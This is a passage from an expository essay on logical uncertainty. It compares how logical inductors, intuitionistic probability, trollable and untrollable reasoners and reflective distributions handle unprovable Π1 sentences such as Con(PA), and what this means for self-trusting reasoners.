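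Someone who is sure of Con(PA) can add it to the axioms or condition on it. Conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence consistent with its axioms gives a logical inductor over the enlarged theory, T₁. The new inductor assigns probability 1 to Con(PA). But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T₁ does not prove its own consistency, so the new inductor is unsure of Con(T₁) instead.

### Confirming universal laws

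*Logical Induction* lists seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a logically uncertain reasoner. The criterion directly secures two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and Garrabrant and colleagues derive ten more from it. The thirteenth on the list is Gaifman inductivity, which requires the reasoner to become nearly certain of a universal claim as it confirms the claim's instances. They describe this as generalising well, but their algorithm cannot do it. They also note that computability and limiting coherence are together enough to rule this property out, which agrees with the argument about settled stages.

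The loss also affects empirical laws. Add a symbol B for "is black" to the language, with no axioms about it, and number the ravens as before. Let L be the law that every x is B, and let E_n be the evidence that ravens 0 to n are black. L is consistent with PA, so it has a positive limiting probability. Since L implies every E_n, P(E_n) falls to a limit above 0, and the ratio P(E_(n+1))/P(E_n) tends to 1. This ratio is the probability that the next raven is black given the evidence so far, so the reasoner becomes practically certain that it will be.

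A logical inductor does not become certain about the law. One theory contains the sentences "raven 0 is black", "raven 1 is black" and so on for every numeral, plus "some x is not black". A program can list these sentences, and they are consistent with PA because any finite number of them leave room for a later exception. By uniform non-dogmatism, this theory keeps some fixed probability ε however many black ravens appear, so P(L | E_n) never exceeds 1 − ε. The inductor therefore resembles the reasoner who allowed for an unnumbered white raven and whose confidence in the law stopped at 50%.

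I think this loss is smaller than it first appears. If someone predicts the color of each new raven correctly and says only that all ravens are probably black, no observation could show them to be wrong. The doubt is harder to defend in arithmetic, because every object there is numbered.

### The amount of doubt is a choice

Non-dogmatism implies that belief in Con(PA) settles between 0 and 1, but not where, which depends partly on how the reasoner is built. The relevant result is about universal inductors, a variant whose beliefs are about an infinite sequence of bits and form a proper probability distribution at every finite stage. Given finitely many alternatives, exactly one of which must hold and each of which depends on only finitely many bits, and any positive rational probabilities for them that add up to 1, there is a universal inductor whose beliefs converge to exactly those probabilities.

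The proof adds one trader to the usual construction and gives it a much larger budget than the others. Suppose the target for a sentence is 0.9 and the current price is 0.7. The new trader buys 0.2 of a share, the difference between the two, for 14 cents. It gains 6 cents if the sentence is true and loses 14 cents if it is false. Weighted by the target probabilities, the average gain is

0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 14 = 4 cents.

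If the price is above the target, the trader sells, and the weighted average is again positive. If the price settled anywhere other than 0.9, the sum of these averages would grow without limit, so the trader's gains would be unbounded in at least one of the two cases. The construction prevents this, so the price must settle at 0.9. The trader's losses are also bounded, because the weighted average cannot fall below 0, and so a large loss in one case would require a large gain in the other. The other traders therefore still cannot exploit the prices.

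With small changes, the proof also works for logical inductors over PA. The alternatives can be Con(PA) and its negation, because PA disproves neither. One logical inductor can therefore settle on a probability of 0.999999 for Con(PA) and another on 0.000001, though both become confident of every C_n.

A designer who trusts PA can make the remaining doubt about Con(PA) as small as they like. But the logical induction criterion does not favour an inductor that gives Con(PA) high probability over one that gives it low probability, so the high confidence has to come from the designer. The method also controls only finitely many alternatives at a time.

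### Do results about the limit matter?

All these reasoners face the earlier objection by Mercier and colleagues that probabilities computed in the limit converge at no known rate. That group considers such probabilities as useless to finite beings as ones that arithmetic cannot define, because we cannot even tell from the current estimate whether the limit is higher or lower. A program that approached a probability from below would at least support statements such as "the probability is 0.6 or more".

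The objection applies to the limiting belief in Con(PA). If a logical inductor's price for Con(PA) is 0.93 after a year, we cannot infer that the limit is near 0.93. A better algorithm could not provide a computable rate of convergence for every sentence, because a program could use those rates to compute a coherent distribution to any accuracy, which is impossible.

But the main guarantees of logical induction concern beliefs on particular days, and Mercier and colleagues do not discuss them. Each day, a program calculates the prices exactly, as rational numbers. These prices are not yet coherent, but they increasingly reflect logical patterns whose proofs have not yet been found. At the end of their paper, Mercier and colleagues ask for something close to this, a computable probability function that in some sense learns logically.

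The construction limits the number of certain mistakes in advance. It caps each trader's total gains at an amount that depends on the trader's place in the list and the most it can lose. If the cap is $1,000 for a trader that buys one underpriced theorem at a time and gains at least 10 cents on each, the trader can complete at most 10,000 such purchases. The cap does not limit when they happen.

The guarantees about particular days also concern only a limit. Belief on day n in the nth theorem tends to 1, but we can't infer from this the day from which it will stay above 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that these properties come with "poor convergence bounds", and in *Logical Induction* they call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

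No better algorithm can remove this limitation in general. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence φ, a day N(φ) from which belief in φ stays above 3/4 if φ is a theorem and below 1/4 if PA refutes φ. By the diagonal lemma, some sentence D is provably equivalent to "belief in D on day N(D) is below 1/2". A computer can work out N(D) and the belief on that day, so PA either proves or refutes D. If the belief is below 1/2, D is a theorem, and the belief should have been above 3/4. If the belief is 1/2 or more, PA refutes D, and the belief should have been below 1/4. Both cases are contradictions, so no such program exists.

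The argument assumes only that a program calculates the beliefs, not that they are coherent or non-dogmatic. It therefore rules out a general rate for every computable reasoner, including one with Π1 convergence, whose belief tends to 1 for every theorem and to 0 for every refutable sentence. Rates are possible for narrower classes of sentences. For example, if a sentence is known to have a proof or a refutation of at most a thousand symbols, a reasoner can search all the candidates up to that length. The demand for a rate is therefore no reason to prefer another response to this one. But the published guarantees for logical inductors do not show that their beliefs are good by any day that a real computer could reach.

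## Third response: keep certainty about true Π1 claims and weaken coherence or convergence

The abstract MIRI published calls the coherence properties behind Sawin and Demski's theorem only "plausible", and soon after the 2013 workshop Demski suggested weakening them. The usual defence of coherence is the Dutch book argument, which shows that a person whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Demski objected that this argument assumes every bet is eventually settled, whereas a bet on an undecidable sentence may never be.

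Suppose a reasoner has belief 0.3 in φ and 0.3 in its denial, and sells a $1 bet on each for 30 cents. A bookmaker buys both for 60 cents. One of the two sentences is true, so the reasoner pays out $1 and loses 40 cents. But if each bet pays only when someone proves its sentence in PA, and PA proves neither φ nor its denial, the reasoner never pays anything and keeps the 60 cents. Someone who bought the two bets for 50 cents each would lose $1.

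### Probabilities that leave a gap

*From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (Weatherson 2003) develops this idea and traces it to Gilbert Harman. Its example is a bet on whether a particular person committed a murder. The facts may never come out, so it can be sensible to offer less than 50 cents for a bet on guilt and also for a bet on innocence.

Weatherson's rules for probability leave open which logic decides what follows from what:

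- If A is a contradiction, P(A) = 0.
- If A is a theorem of the logic, P(A) = 1.
- If B follows from A, then P(A) ≤ P(B).
- P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

In ordinary logic, "A or not A" is a theorem, so the last rule makes P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1. In intuitionistic logic, "A or B" requires a proof of A or a proof of B, so "A or not A" is not a theorem. P(A) and P(not A) then add up to P(A or not A), which can be anything from 0 to 1, and the shortfall from 1 is called a probability gap.

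These rules have their own Dutch book argument. Weatherson stipulates that a bet on A pays $1 once A becomes known, and that a bet on "A or B" pays only once A or B becomes known. Bets on A and on B then always pay the same total as bets on "A or B" and on "A and B". Each pair pays nothing if neither A nor B is known, $1 if one is, and $2 if both are. A person who values the two pairs differently violates the fourth rule. Weatherson proves that a person avoids all such mistakes exactly when their beliefs obey the four rules under intuitionistic logic. The proof assumes that a list of bets is worth the sum of its members' values, which he admits is unrealistic.

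The betting argument permits gaps, but it does not support Π1 convergence. If PA is the only source of knowledge, a bet on Con(PA) never pays, so a reasoner has no reason to offer 99 cents for it. A reasoner who wants to be certain of every true Π1 sentence needs some other justification, such as the fact that a false Π1 sentence always has a counterexample.

### Drawing only Π1 sentences

At the workshop, Marcello Herreshoff proposed drastically changing Demski's prior by drawing only Π1 sentences. The rest of the process stays the same, but the resulting theory may be incomplete, so the probability of φ is now the chance that the theory proves φ.

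The random order of the draws doesn't affect the result. With probability 1, the process eventually draws every Π1 sentence, and like the list that put all the Π1 sentences first, it rejects the false ones and keeps the true ones. The result is therefore PA plus all the true Π1 sentences, and every probability is either 0 or 1.

| Sentence φ | P(φ) | P(not φ) |
|---|---|---|
| A true Σ1 or Π1 sentence | 1 | 0 |
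| A true Σ2 sentence | 1 | 0 |
| A true Π2 sentence that follows from a true Π1 sentence | 1 | 0 |
| Any other true Π2 sentence | 0 | 0 |

Hájek showed that this theory leaves some Π2 sentence undecided, so the last row is not empty. Such a sentence is true but gets probability 0, and so does its denial. Here 0 means only that the sentence does not follow from the true Π1 sentences. The reasoner in Sawin and Demski's theorem makes a worse mistake, because it comes arbitrarily close to certainty that a true Π2 sentence is false.

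However, Herreshoff's function assigns 0 to both a sentence in the gap and its denial, so it gives no guidance about which is more likely, even when most mathematicians would bet on the sentence at a hundred to one. Demski thought the proposal might be too limiting for this reason, though he hoped a less extreme version would work.

He also suspected, correctly, that it breaks the rules of intuitionistic probability. The resulting theory uses ordinary logic, so it proves "φ or not φ" even when it proves neither φ nor not φ. The fourth rule then fails, because the left side is 0 + 0 and the right side is 1 + 0. Weatherson mentions earlier accounts of belief with the same feature, such as Glenn Shafer's, which allow belief 0 in both φ and not φ but still require belief 1 in "φ or not φ". Replacing PA with Heyting arithmetic, which has the same axioms but uses intuitionistic logic, fixes the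 problem. Even with all the true Π1 sentences added, Heyting arithmetic proves "A or B" only if it proves A or proves B, so the fourth rule holds.

### Why gaps do not make beliefs settle

Another drawback of Herreshoff's function is that it is not approximable, with or without the repair. It assigns probability 1 to every true Σ2 sentence and 0 to every false one. A program whose guesses converged to these values would decide every Σ2 sentence in the limit, and therefore every Π2 sentence too, which no program can do.

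A natural approach is for a program, at stage n, to keep the Π1 sentences for which it has found no counterexample among the numbers up to n, and to look for a short derivation of φ from them. But if φ is a false Σ2 sentence, every such derivation uses a false Π1 sentence. The program eventually finds a counterexample to that sentence and drops it, but by then it may have found another derivation that uses a different false sentence, so its guess for φ can keep returning to 1.

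Every proposal of this kind has the same difficulty. Suppose that a program satisfies the derivation assumption, so that its belief in whatever follows from a true Π1 sentence tends to 1, and that its beliefs in a sentence and its denial always add up to at most 1. If its belief in the denial of φ tends to 1, its belief in φ must then tend to 0. The earlier argument about the sentence R and its first settled stage needs only this, so the program's belief in R never settles. Using intuitionistic logic does not avoid the problem, because the step from "N* is settled for R" to R or its denial uses only finite calculations.

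A program can have Π1 convergence and beliefs that settle if it ignores implications. For a sentence in Π1 form, one such program outputs 1 until it finds a counterexample and 0 from then on. For any other sentence, it outputs 0 until it finds a proof in PA and 1 from then on. Each belief changes at most once. But suppose the last pair of twin primes ends at some number a. The program is then certain that there is no pair above a, yet its belief that there are only finitely many pairs stays at 0 forever unless PA proves it. This is a serious drawback, because the second claim follows from the first in a single step.

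### What a program can come to believe exactly when it is true

The other option is to let some beliefs keep changing forever. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) gives a useful standard for judging such beliefs. Under this standard, a method verifies a claim if it never leads to a false belief, and leads to permanent belief in the claim exactly when the claim is true. Watching a computer run an unknown program can verify that the program halts, but not that it runs forever.

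A limiting verifier may make mistakes along the way, but it must settle on believing the claim if and only if the claim is true. For example, suppose someone reveals an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time. A method that believes "every digit is 0" until it sees a 1 is a limiting verifier for that claim.

A claim about the sequence is closed if, whenever it is false, some finite number of digits refutes it. Genin and Kelly's theorem implies that a claim has a limiting verifier exactly when it is equivalent to a finite or infinite list of closed claims joined by "or". For example, "there are only finitely many 1s" has a limiting verifier because it is equivalent to "there is no 1 after position 0, or none after position 1, or none after position 2, …".

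The claim "there are infinitely many 1s" has no limiting verifier. If a method were one, we could show it 1s until it believed the claim, then 0s until it stopped. It would have to stop at some point, because otherwise it would settle on believing the claim about a sequence with only finitely many 1s. Repeating this forever produces a sequence with infinitely many 1s on which the method stops believing the claim infinitely often.

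Arithmetic requires a slightly different question, because a sentence about the natural numbers has a fixed truth value, and a program that always gives the same answer can be right about any single sentence by luck. The question is whether one program can serve as a limiting verifier for every sentence of a class. Such a program exists for the Σ2 sentences. Given "there is an x such that for every y, F(x, y)", it tries the candidates for x in order. It believes the sentence while its current candidate survives, and withdraws that belief for one stage whenever a counterexample eliminates the candidate. If the sentence is true, the program eventually reaches a candidate that survives forever. If the sentence is false, the program withdraws its belief infinitely many times.

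No program can do this for every Π2 sentence. If one could, we could run it on "there are infinitely many twin primes", run the Σ2 program on the negation, and at each stage guess that the true sentence is the one whose program has gone longer without withdrawing belief. The guesses would eventually be right and stay right. The same procedure would decide every Π2 sentence in the limit, which is impossible.

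Beliefs that never settle are closely related to probability gaps. Suppose a program's belief in φ keeps moving between 0.2 and 0.9, and its belief in the denial is always 1 minus this. Its long-run minimum belief is then 0.2 for φ and 0.1 for the denial. If we count only these minimums as the program's lasting beliefs, they add up to 0.3 and leave a gap of 0.7.

The reasoner described earlier that sets its belief in φ to b/(a + b) shows the connection between coherence and convergence. At every stage, its beliefs in R and the denial of R add up to 1. But its belief in R keeps changing by more than 1/8, so its lasting beliefs in the two add up to at most 7/8.

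A simpler program has Herreshoff's probabilities as the long-run minimums of its guesses, although no program's guesses converge to them. It gives φ probability 1 while its first remaining argument for φ from a Π1 sentence stands, and probability 0 for one stage each time it has to reject that argument. If φ follows from a true Π1 sentence, the rejections eventually stop and the long-run minimum is 1. Otherwise they continue forever and the minimum is 0. The drawback is that anyone who has to act on these probabilities can't tell, at any given stage, whether a 1 will last or is about to drop to 0.

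### Beliefs that an adversary can push up and down

The beliefs just described change because of the sentences themselves. As mentioned earlier, the order in which proofs arrive can also keep a reasoner's beliefs from settling. Demski showed this in 2016 for reasoners that update by ordinary conditioning, and called them "trollable". The simplest version of his result, in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant. It makes four assumptions:

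- A program calculates the reasoner's probabilities.
- The probabilities respect "and", "or" and "not", but need not respect other consequences of PA.
- No theorem of PA has probability 0.
- When the reasoner sees a proof of a theorem t, it conditions on t.

Let x be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. An adversary who wants to lower the reasoner's belief in x looks for a theorem t for which P(t | x) is at most 1/2. Such a theorem must exist. Otherwise, conditional on x, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, so a program could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible.

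Since t is a theorem, so is "x implies t", and the adversary proves this to the reasoner. Conditioning on it rules out the cases where x is true and t is false, which make up at least half the probability of x, but none of the cases where x is false. The odds of x therefore fall by at least half. The reasoner's new probabilities still meet all the assumptions, so the adversary can repeat this with another theorem. If belief in x starts at 50%, it is at most 33% after one such theorem, 20% after two, and about 0.1% after ten. To raise belief in x, the adversary does the same with "not x".

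Every statement the adversary makes is true. Demski compares the effect to learning that the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, the theorem that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. Someone who finds this conclusion hard to believe may become less confident in the axiom.

For some sentences the swings can go on forever. If the probability of every sentence eventually reached 0 or 1, theorems could only reach 1 and refutable sentences could only reach 0. A program could then separate the two groups by waiting, but no program can do this. So the reasoner keeps its limited coherence but can lose convergence. It can also lose Π1 convergence. If it starts out unsure of Con(PA), an adversary can push its belief in this true Π1 sentence as low as they like.

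The adversary can also manipulate beliefs about a sentence before someone proves it, so the manipulation can matter even if beliefs about undecidable sentences don't matter much. Demski worried less about hostile strangers than about a reasoner that misleads itself when it chooses which proofs to look for.

Demski's own theorem is about reasoners that condition on "t is provable" instead of t, and the idea for its proof came from Garrabrant's argument. These reasoners follow GLS, a logic of provability that includes the principle that whatever is provable is true. Demski's *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016) later called this a "highly questionable" model of limited rationality. Those doubts do not affect Garrabrant's version, which does not use GLS. An adversary that lacks the computing power to find theorems that halve the odds may also succeed. Demski's *You can't beat a troll by predicting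 it* (2016) sketches an argument that smaller reductions are enough.

### A method whose beliefs settle in any order

Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the trouble comes from ignoring how the reasoner got its information. If a person draws coloured balls from a pit and shows them to you, what you should infer about the rest depends on whether the draws are random. In 2018 Demski published a construction by Sam Eisenstat that takes the source of the theorems into account in a simple way.

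Eisenstat's reasoner assigns probabilities as if a random process were producing an endless sequence of sentences. The process draws each sentence φ with a fixed positive weight μ(φ) and skips any that truth tables can show to contradict the sentences already in the sequence. When the reasoner sees a proof of a theorem, it conditions on that theorem being the next sentence in the sequence. Its belief in x is the probability that x appears somewhere in the sequence. A program can calculate this probability to any accuracy because truth tables are enough to check for the contradictions.

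This small change defeats the adversary. As long as the announcements have not settled x, the next one could be x itself, however many implications the reasoner has seen. This has probability at least μ(x), so belief in x cannot fall below μ(x). For the same reason, it cannot rise above 1 − μ(not x). If μ(x) is 1/1000 and μ(not x) is 1/2000, belief in x stays between 0.1% and 99.95% until the announcements settle x.

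The beliefs also converge. Let x be a sentence that the announcements never settle. According to *An Untrollable Mathematician*, one can choose a finite list of unsettled sentences, including x, such that the imagined random draws will almost certainly settle x before producing any sentence outside the list. The sentences on the list have only finitely many combinations of truth values, so the announcements eventually stop ruling any out. A later theorem can connect x to a sentence outside the list, but this hardly affects belief in x, because the draws will probably settle x before producing that sentence.

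The limit depends only on which sentences nature announces, not on their order. Eisenstat's method therefore converges, and its limit is coherent with PA if every theorem of PA eventually appears, but it lacks Π1 convergence. The bounds show that Π1 convergence fails for every true Π1 sentence that PA cannot prove. If all the announcements are theorems of PA, belief in Con(PA) cannot exceed 1 − μ(not Con(PA)).

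If nature also announced every true Π1 sentence, the method would become certain of them all and its beliefs would still converge. But no program can list the true Π1 sentences, so none can make these announcements. A program that announced a Π1 sentence after a long search found no counterexample would sometimes announce a false one, and the reasoner cannot take an announcement back.

Readers' comments on Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018) raise two objections. The first is that, for most sentences, the lower bound on probability is too small to constrain an adversary much. The weights add up to 1, so fewer than a hundred sentences can have a weight above 1%, and the bound for every other sentence is at most 1%. This is a fair criticism of beliefs at any finite stage, though convergence ensures that large swings eventually stop. The second objection is that the reasoner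 never learns that someone is selecting its evidence. After a thousand misleading theorems, it still expects the next one to be drawn at random with the same weights as before.

### Impossible worlds

Mercier and colleagues suggest another way to weaken coherence at the end of their 2026 paper. One could assign probabilities to "impossible worlds", which are sets of sentences that need not be consistent. The reasoner would not have to know every theorem of PA. It would only have to meet the condition

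P(B | A and (A implies B)) = 1,

so that it believes B once it has learned both A and "A implies B".

Any probabilities that respect "and", "or" and "not" already meet this condition whenever the conditional probability is defined. Eisenstat's method therefore meets it. Garrabrant's manipulable reasoners also meet it, so the condition alone does not make beliefs settle. A more radical version could allow worlds that contain both A and "not A", or neither. Garrabrant's argument would not directly apply, because it needs the probabilities of a sentence and its denial to add up to 1. Mercier and colleagues leave the details to future work, and do not say what such a reasoner would come to believe about true Π1 sentences.

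## Where the responses part: self-trust, the standard numbers and the cost of the errors

The three responses differ in how they treat true Π1 sentences that PA cannot prove. The best response depends on how useful certainty about these sentences would be, how much harm the resulting errors do, and whether a reasoner should aim at the truth about the standard numbers.

### Trusting one's own axioms

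Demski wanted Π1 convergence mainly because consistency claims are Π1. PA cannot prove Con(PA), but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* explains that one can strengthen PA by adding Con(PA) as an axiom, or by adding stronger axioms that partly express that PA's theorems are true. Normally a person has to decide to add these axioms. A reasoner with Π1 convergence would come to accept Con(PA) without that decision, along with the consistency of any other consistent axioms it was given. Demski hoped that such a reasoner could gradually strengthen its own mathematics.

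The wider aim was a machine that can trust its own reasoning. Yudkowsky (2013) describes the obstacle in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. Löb's theorem implies that PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ. An AI system that reasons in PA therefore cannot prove in general that a successor using PA will prove only true theorems. In the most obvious design, it could approve only successors with weaker axioms, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

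Π1 convergence helps with this. Under the derivation assumption, the reasoner becomes certain of every sentence of the form "if PA proves φ, then φ". If PA proves φ, the conditional is a theorem. If PA doesn't prove φ, then "no number codes a proof of φ" is a true Π1 sentence, and the conditional follows from it.

Knowing that axioms are consistent is of limited use, however. PA together with the denial of Con(PA) is consistent, and the reasoner will come to accept that it is, but adopting those axioms would be a mistake. The consistency of a theory that contains PA guarantees only that its Π1 theorems are true, since the theory would also prove the negation of any false Π1 sentence. A reasoner with Π1 convergence becomes certain of every true Π1 sentence anyway, so in the limit the consistency claim adds nothing to its beliefs about Π1 sentences.

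### The reflection principle

A reasoner whose beliefs change is not a set of axioms, so trusting itself must also involve accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. A paper by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, which MIRI announced in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), made this precise. They add a symbol Pr to the language, so that sentences can mention the reasoner's probabilities. The reflection principle says that for every sentence φ of the enlarged language and all rational numbers a and b,

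if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

P gives the actual probabilities, and Pr is the symbol that refers to them. For example, if the reasoner gives the twin prime conjecture probability 0.64, it must be certain that this probability lies between 0.63 and 0.65.

Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Suppose a reasoner gives it probability 0.2. By the reflection principle, the reasoner is certain that this probability is below 0.3. It is therefore certain that the sentence is true, and the probability should have been 1. If the reasoner gives it 0.4 instead, it is certain that the sentence is false, so the probability should have been 0. The only possible value is 0.3. The reasoner is then certain that its probability for the sentence lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but assigns only a 30% chance to that probability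 being below 0.3.

Under the converse of the principle, whenever the reasoner is certain that its probability for a sentence lies between a and b, that probability would in fact lie between a and b. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows why no coherent distribution can satisfy both the principle and its converse. By the diagonal lemma, some sentence V is provably equivalent to "Pr(V) < 1".

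- If P(V) were below 1, the reflection principle would make the reasoner certain that Pr(V) < 1, and so certain of V. P(V) would then be 1, a contradiction.
- So P(V) = 1, and the reasoner is certain that Pr(V) < 1. This is false, so the converse fails.

The reasoner is wrong only in believing that Pr(V) is less than 1, and the error is smaller than any positive fraction. Since P(V) is above 0.999, the reasoner is certain that Pr(V) is above 0.999, and the same holds for every other fraction below 1.

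Christiano and his co-authors use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that reflective distributions exist. They assign to each coherent distribution Q the set of coherent distributions that are certain of every true statement placing one of Q's probabilities strictly between two fractions. Kakutani's theorem implies that some distribution belongs to its own set, so it is reflective. The proof doesn't show how to calculate such a distribution.

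A reflective reasoner cannot be certain that it is reflective. By the same argument as before, the reflection principle and the rules of probability for Pr together imply that V is false. Since P(V) = 1, the reasoner assigns probability 0 to their conjunction, which is a true general statement about itself.

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, find a related limit on exact self-knowledge. Their basic system assigns probability 1 to whatever it proves, including sentences about probability. Adding the axiom "if Pr(φ) = 1, then Pr(Pr(φ) = 1) = 1" makes the system inconsistent. The converse, that a reasoner who is certain of being certain really is certain, can be added without contradiction. They note that their proof rules out a system that has the first principle as an axiom, but does not rule out a reasoner of whom the principle is true.

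### What Π1 convergence adds to self-knowledge

Demski noticed that Π1 convergence brings something very like the reflection principle. Let f(φ, n) again be the reasoner's belief in φ at stage n. A strict bound on its lasting belief is the following claim:

There are numbers N and k such that at every stage n > N, f(φ, n) lies between a + 1/k and b − 1/k.

If the beliefs settle, the claim means that their limit is strictly between a and b. It is Σ2 because, once N and k are fixed, a computer can check each stage. If the claim is true, it follows from a true Π1 sentence, so by the derivation assumption the reasoner becomes certain of the claim.

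Suppose, for example, that belief in the twin prime conjecture stays between 0.62 and 0.66 after stage 1,000. This claim is then a true Π1 sentence, and it implies that the lasting belief is strictly between 0.6 and 0.7. The argument works even if the belief keeps moving within this range forever, which matters because a reasoner that meets both the derivation and negation assumptions has some beliefs that never settle.

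The converse fails because the derivation assumption does not stop the reasoner from believing false Σ2 sentences. One such sentence is the denial of G, the sentence used in the proof of Sawin and Demski's theorem. The denial states that belief in G stays above some positive bound, and the reasoner comes arbitrarily close to certainty about this at the stages where its belief in G is close to zero.

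G closely resembles the denial of V, because each is roughly the claim that it has probability 0 itself. The denial of V amounts to "Pr(V) = 1", and so to the claim that the denial has probability 0. G and the denial of V are both true, and the reasoner rejects both, so the two properties lead to the same kind of mistake.

A distribution can satisfy the reflection principle without Π1 convergence. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* describes a coherent distribution, due partly to Sam Eisenstat, that a program with a halting oracle can calculate to any accuracy. The construction replaces the symbol Pr with an arithmetical formula that defines the distribution itself. To prevent the axioms from contradicting any reflection claim, it first searches for a proof that the distribution does not behave in some particular way. If it found one, it would make the distribution behave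 in exactly that way. The axioms are consistent, so it never finds such a proof and goes on to calculate a reflective distribution.

This distribution is approximable, so by the 5/8 bound it lacks Π1 convergence. It still makes the error, because it assigns probability 1 to V, a false Σ2 sentence of arithmetic, and probability 0 to V's negation, a true Π2 sentence. The axioms also imply very little about the distribution, which makes it less useful for a reasoner that wants to prove things about itself. A commenter replied that one could condition the distribution on observations of its own behaviour instead.

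Logical inductors have a more modest kind of self-knowledge. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if someone can efficiently write down a pattern in an inductor's daily beliefs, such as "today's price of this sentence is between 40 and 50 cents", the probability the inductor gives the pattern approaches 1 on days when it holds and 0 on days when it fails. This result concerns beliefs on particular days. A logical inductor's limiting beliefs cannot satisfy the reflection principle, because they would have to give V probability 1, and non-dogmatism allows that only for theorems.

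Self-knowledge is a weak reason to demand Π1 convergence, because reasoners without Π1 convergence can also have it. The stronger reason is that a reasoner with Π1 convergence would come to trust PA's proofs case by case.

### Errors in beliefs about oneself

Demski found the errors that mirror the failures of reflection "quite tolerable". A reader of Yudkowsky's post had complained that the principle holds in only one direction, and one of the paper's authors replied that programmers never rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers either. It seems enough for a reasoner to know its probabilities to within any chosen margin.

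Some self-referential sentences describe realistic situations, though. Campbell-Moore's *Self-Referential Probability* (2016) adapts an example in which Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. Alice cannot feign this, so she will get the promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below 1/2. Similar cases can arise whenever other people respond to what a reasoner believes.

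Very small errors can also matter when they are divided by a very small number. In another reader's example, option A pays $10 unless a certain self-referential sentence with probability 0.1 is true, and option B always pays $5. A is worth $9 on average, but suppose the agent calculates its value conditional on choosing it. If the agent is practically certain to choose B, it may give choosing A an infinitesimal probability. The sentence's conditional probability is then a ratio of two infinitesimals, which the reflection principle allows to be above 1/2. If it is, A looks worth less than $5, so the agent chooses B, as it expected. The fault may lie in the way the agent makes decisions, but an infinitesimal margin of error has cost it $4 on average.

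### Errors in ordinary mathematics

Demski also warned that there could be many errors besides those about the reasoner itself. Whether a reasoner must become certain of a given true Π2 sentence, "for every x there is a y with F(x, y)", depends on how far one must search for y.

Suppose PA proves that a certain program computes h(x) for every x, and suppose that for every x some y below h(x) does satisfy F(x, y). Then "for every x there is a y below h(x) with F(x, y)" is in effect a true Π1 sentence, and the Π2 sentence follows from it in PA. By the derivation assumption, belief in the Π2 sentence tends to 1.

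The twin prime conjecture probably belongs to this group, as explained earlier, and the Collatz conjecture probably does too. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even, or triples it and adds 1 when it is odd. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps. The usual estimates suggest that every n reaches 1 within n + 1,000 steps. If they are right, this bound is a true Π1 sentence that implies the conjecture.

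Such a bound always exists when a Π2 sentence follows from a true Π1 sentence. PA then proves that, for every x, a search for either a suitable y or a counterexample to the Π1 sentence will end. The Π1 sentence is true, so it has no counterexample and the search always finds a suitable y.

Goodstein's theorem is a true Π2 sentence without such a bound. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in base 2, with the exponents also in base 2. Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is written in base 3 in the same way, every 3 is changed to a 4, 1 is subtracted, and so on. The sequence from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence from 4 also reaches 0, but only after more than 10^(121,000,000) steps. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA cannot prove this. The sequence lengths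 outgrow every function computed by a program that PA can prove halts on every input.

Goodstein's theorem therefore does not follow from any true Π1 sentence. Herreshoff's function gives both the theorem and its denial probability 0, and some programs do worse by repeatedly rejecting the theorem. One such program works as follows at stage n:

1. It lists the first n Π1 sentences, leaving out any with a counterexample below n.
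2. It adds the other sentences among the first n sentences of arithmetic to the end of the list.
3. It goes down the list and accepts each sentence, unless truth tables show a conflict with the sentences already accepted and the theorems of PA found so far. In that case it accepts the negation.

The program assigns belief 1 to sentences it has accepted, 0 to those it has rejected and 1/2 to those it has not reached. False Π1 sentences eventually drop out of the first part of the list, so the program eventually accepts each true Π1 sentence permanently, along with whatever PA derives from it. The program satisfies both assumptions of the proof about G.

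Let C be the Π2 sentence "every Σ1 sentence that PA proves is true". C implies that the true Π1 sentences never conflict with PA or with each other, and PA can carry out the rest of the proof about G for this program. So PA proves that C implies G. Once the program has found this proof, it cannot accept C at a stage where it rejects G. It rejects G at infinitely many stages, so it rejects C at infinitely many stages too. PA also proves that C is equivalent to Goodstein's theorem, so the program keeps rejecting Goodstein's theorem as well, although neither sentence mentions the program.

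A programmer can prevent this by adding Goodstein's theorem to the axioms. The same fix works for any other true Π2 sentence, so there is no such sentence that every reasoner has to reject. But if T is the enlarged theory, a program built on T in the same way repeatedly rejects the sentence "if T proves a Σ1 sentence, then that sentence is true".

The first program undermines the original case for Π1 convergence. It becomes certain of each sentence "if PA proves φ, then φ", but keeps rejecting the general statement that every Σ1 sentence PA proves is true.

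No open conjecture in number theory is known to be affected in this way. A conjecture is at risk only if it is true and y is sometimes too large for any bound of the kind described above to hold. Proving such a bound for a particular conjecture would show that the conjecture is safe if it is true.

### Are the standard numbers the right target?

One can defend permanent doubt about Con(PA) by pointing out that first-order logic cannot exclude objects beyond the standard numbers. Demski said that reserving some belief for a counterexample fits the semantics of this logic, although he thought one should rule it out for the natural numbers. Second-order logic, which also quantifies over sets of numbers, can single out the standard numbers, but it does not give a computable reasoner what it needs because no program can list all its valid sentences.

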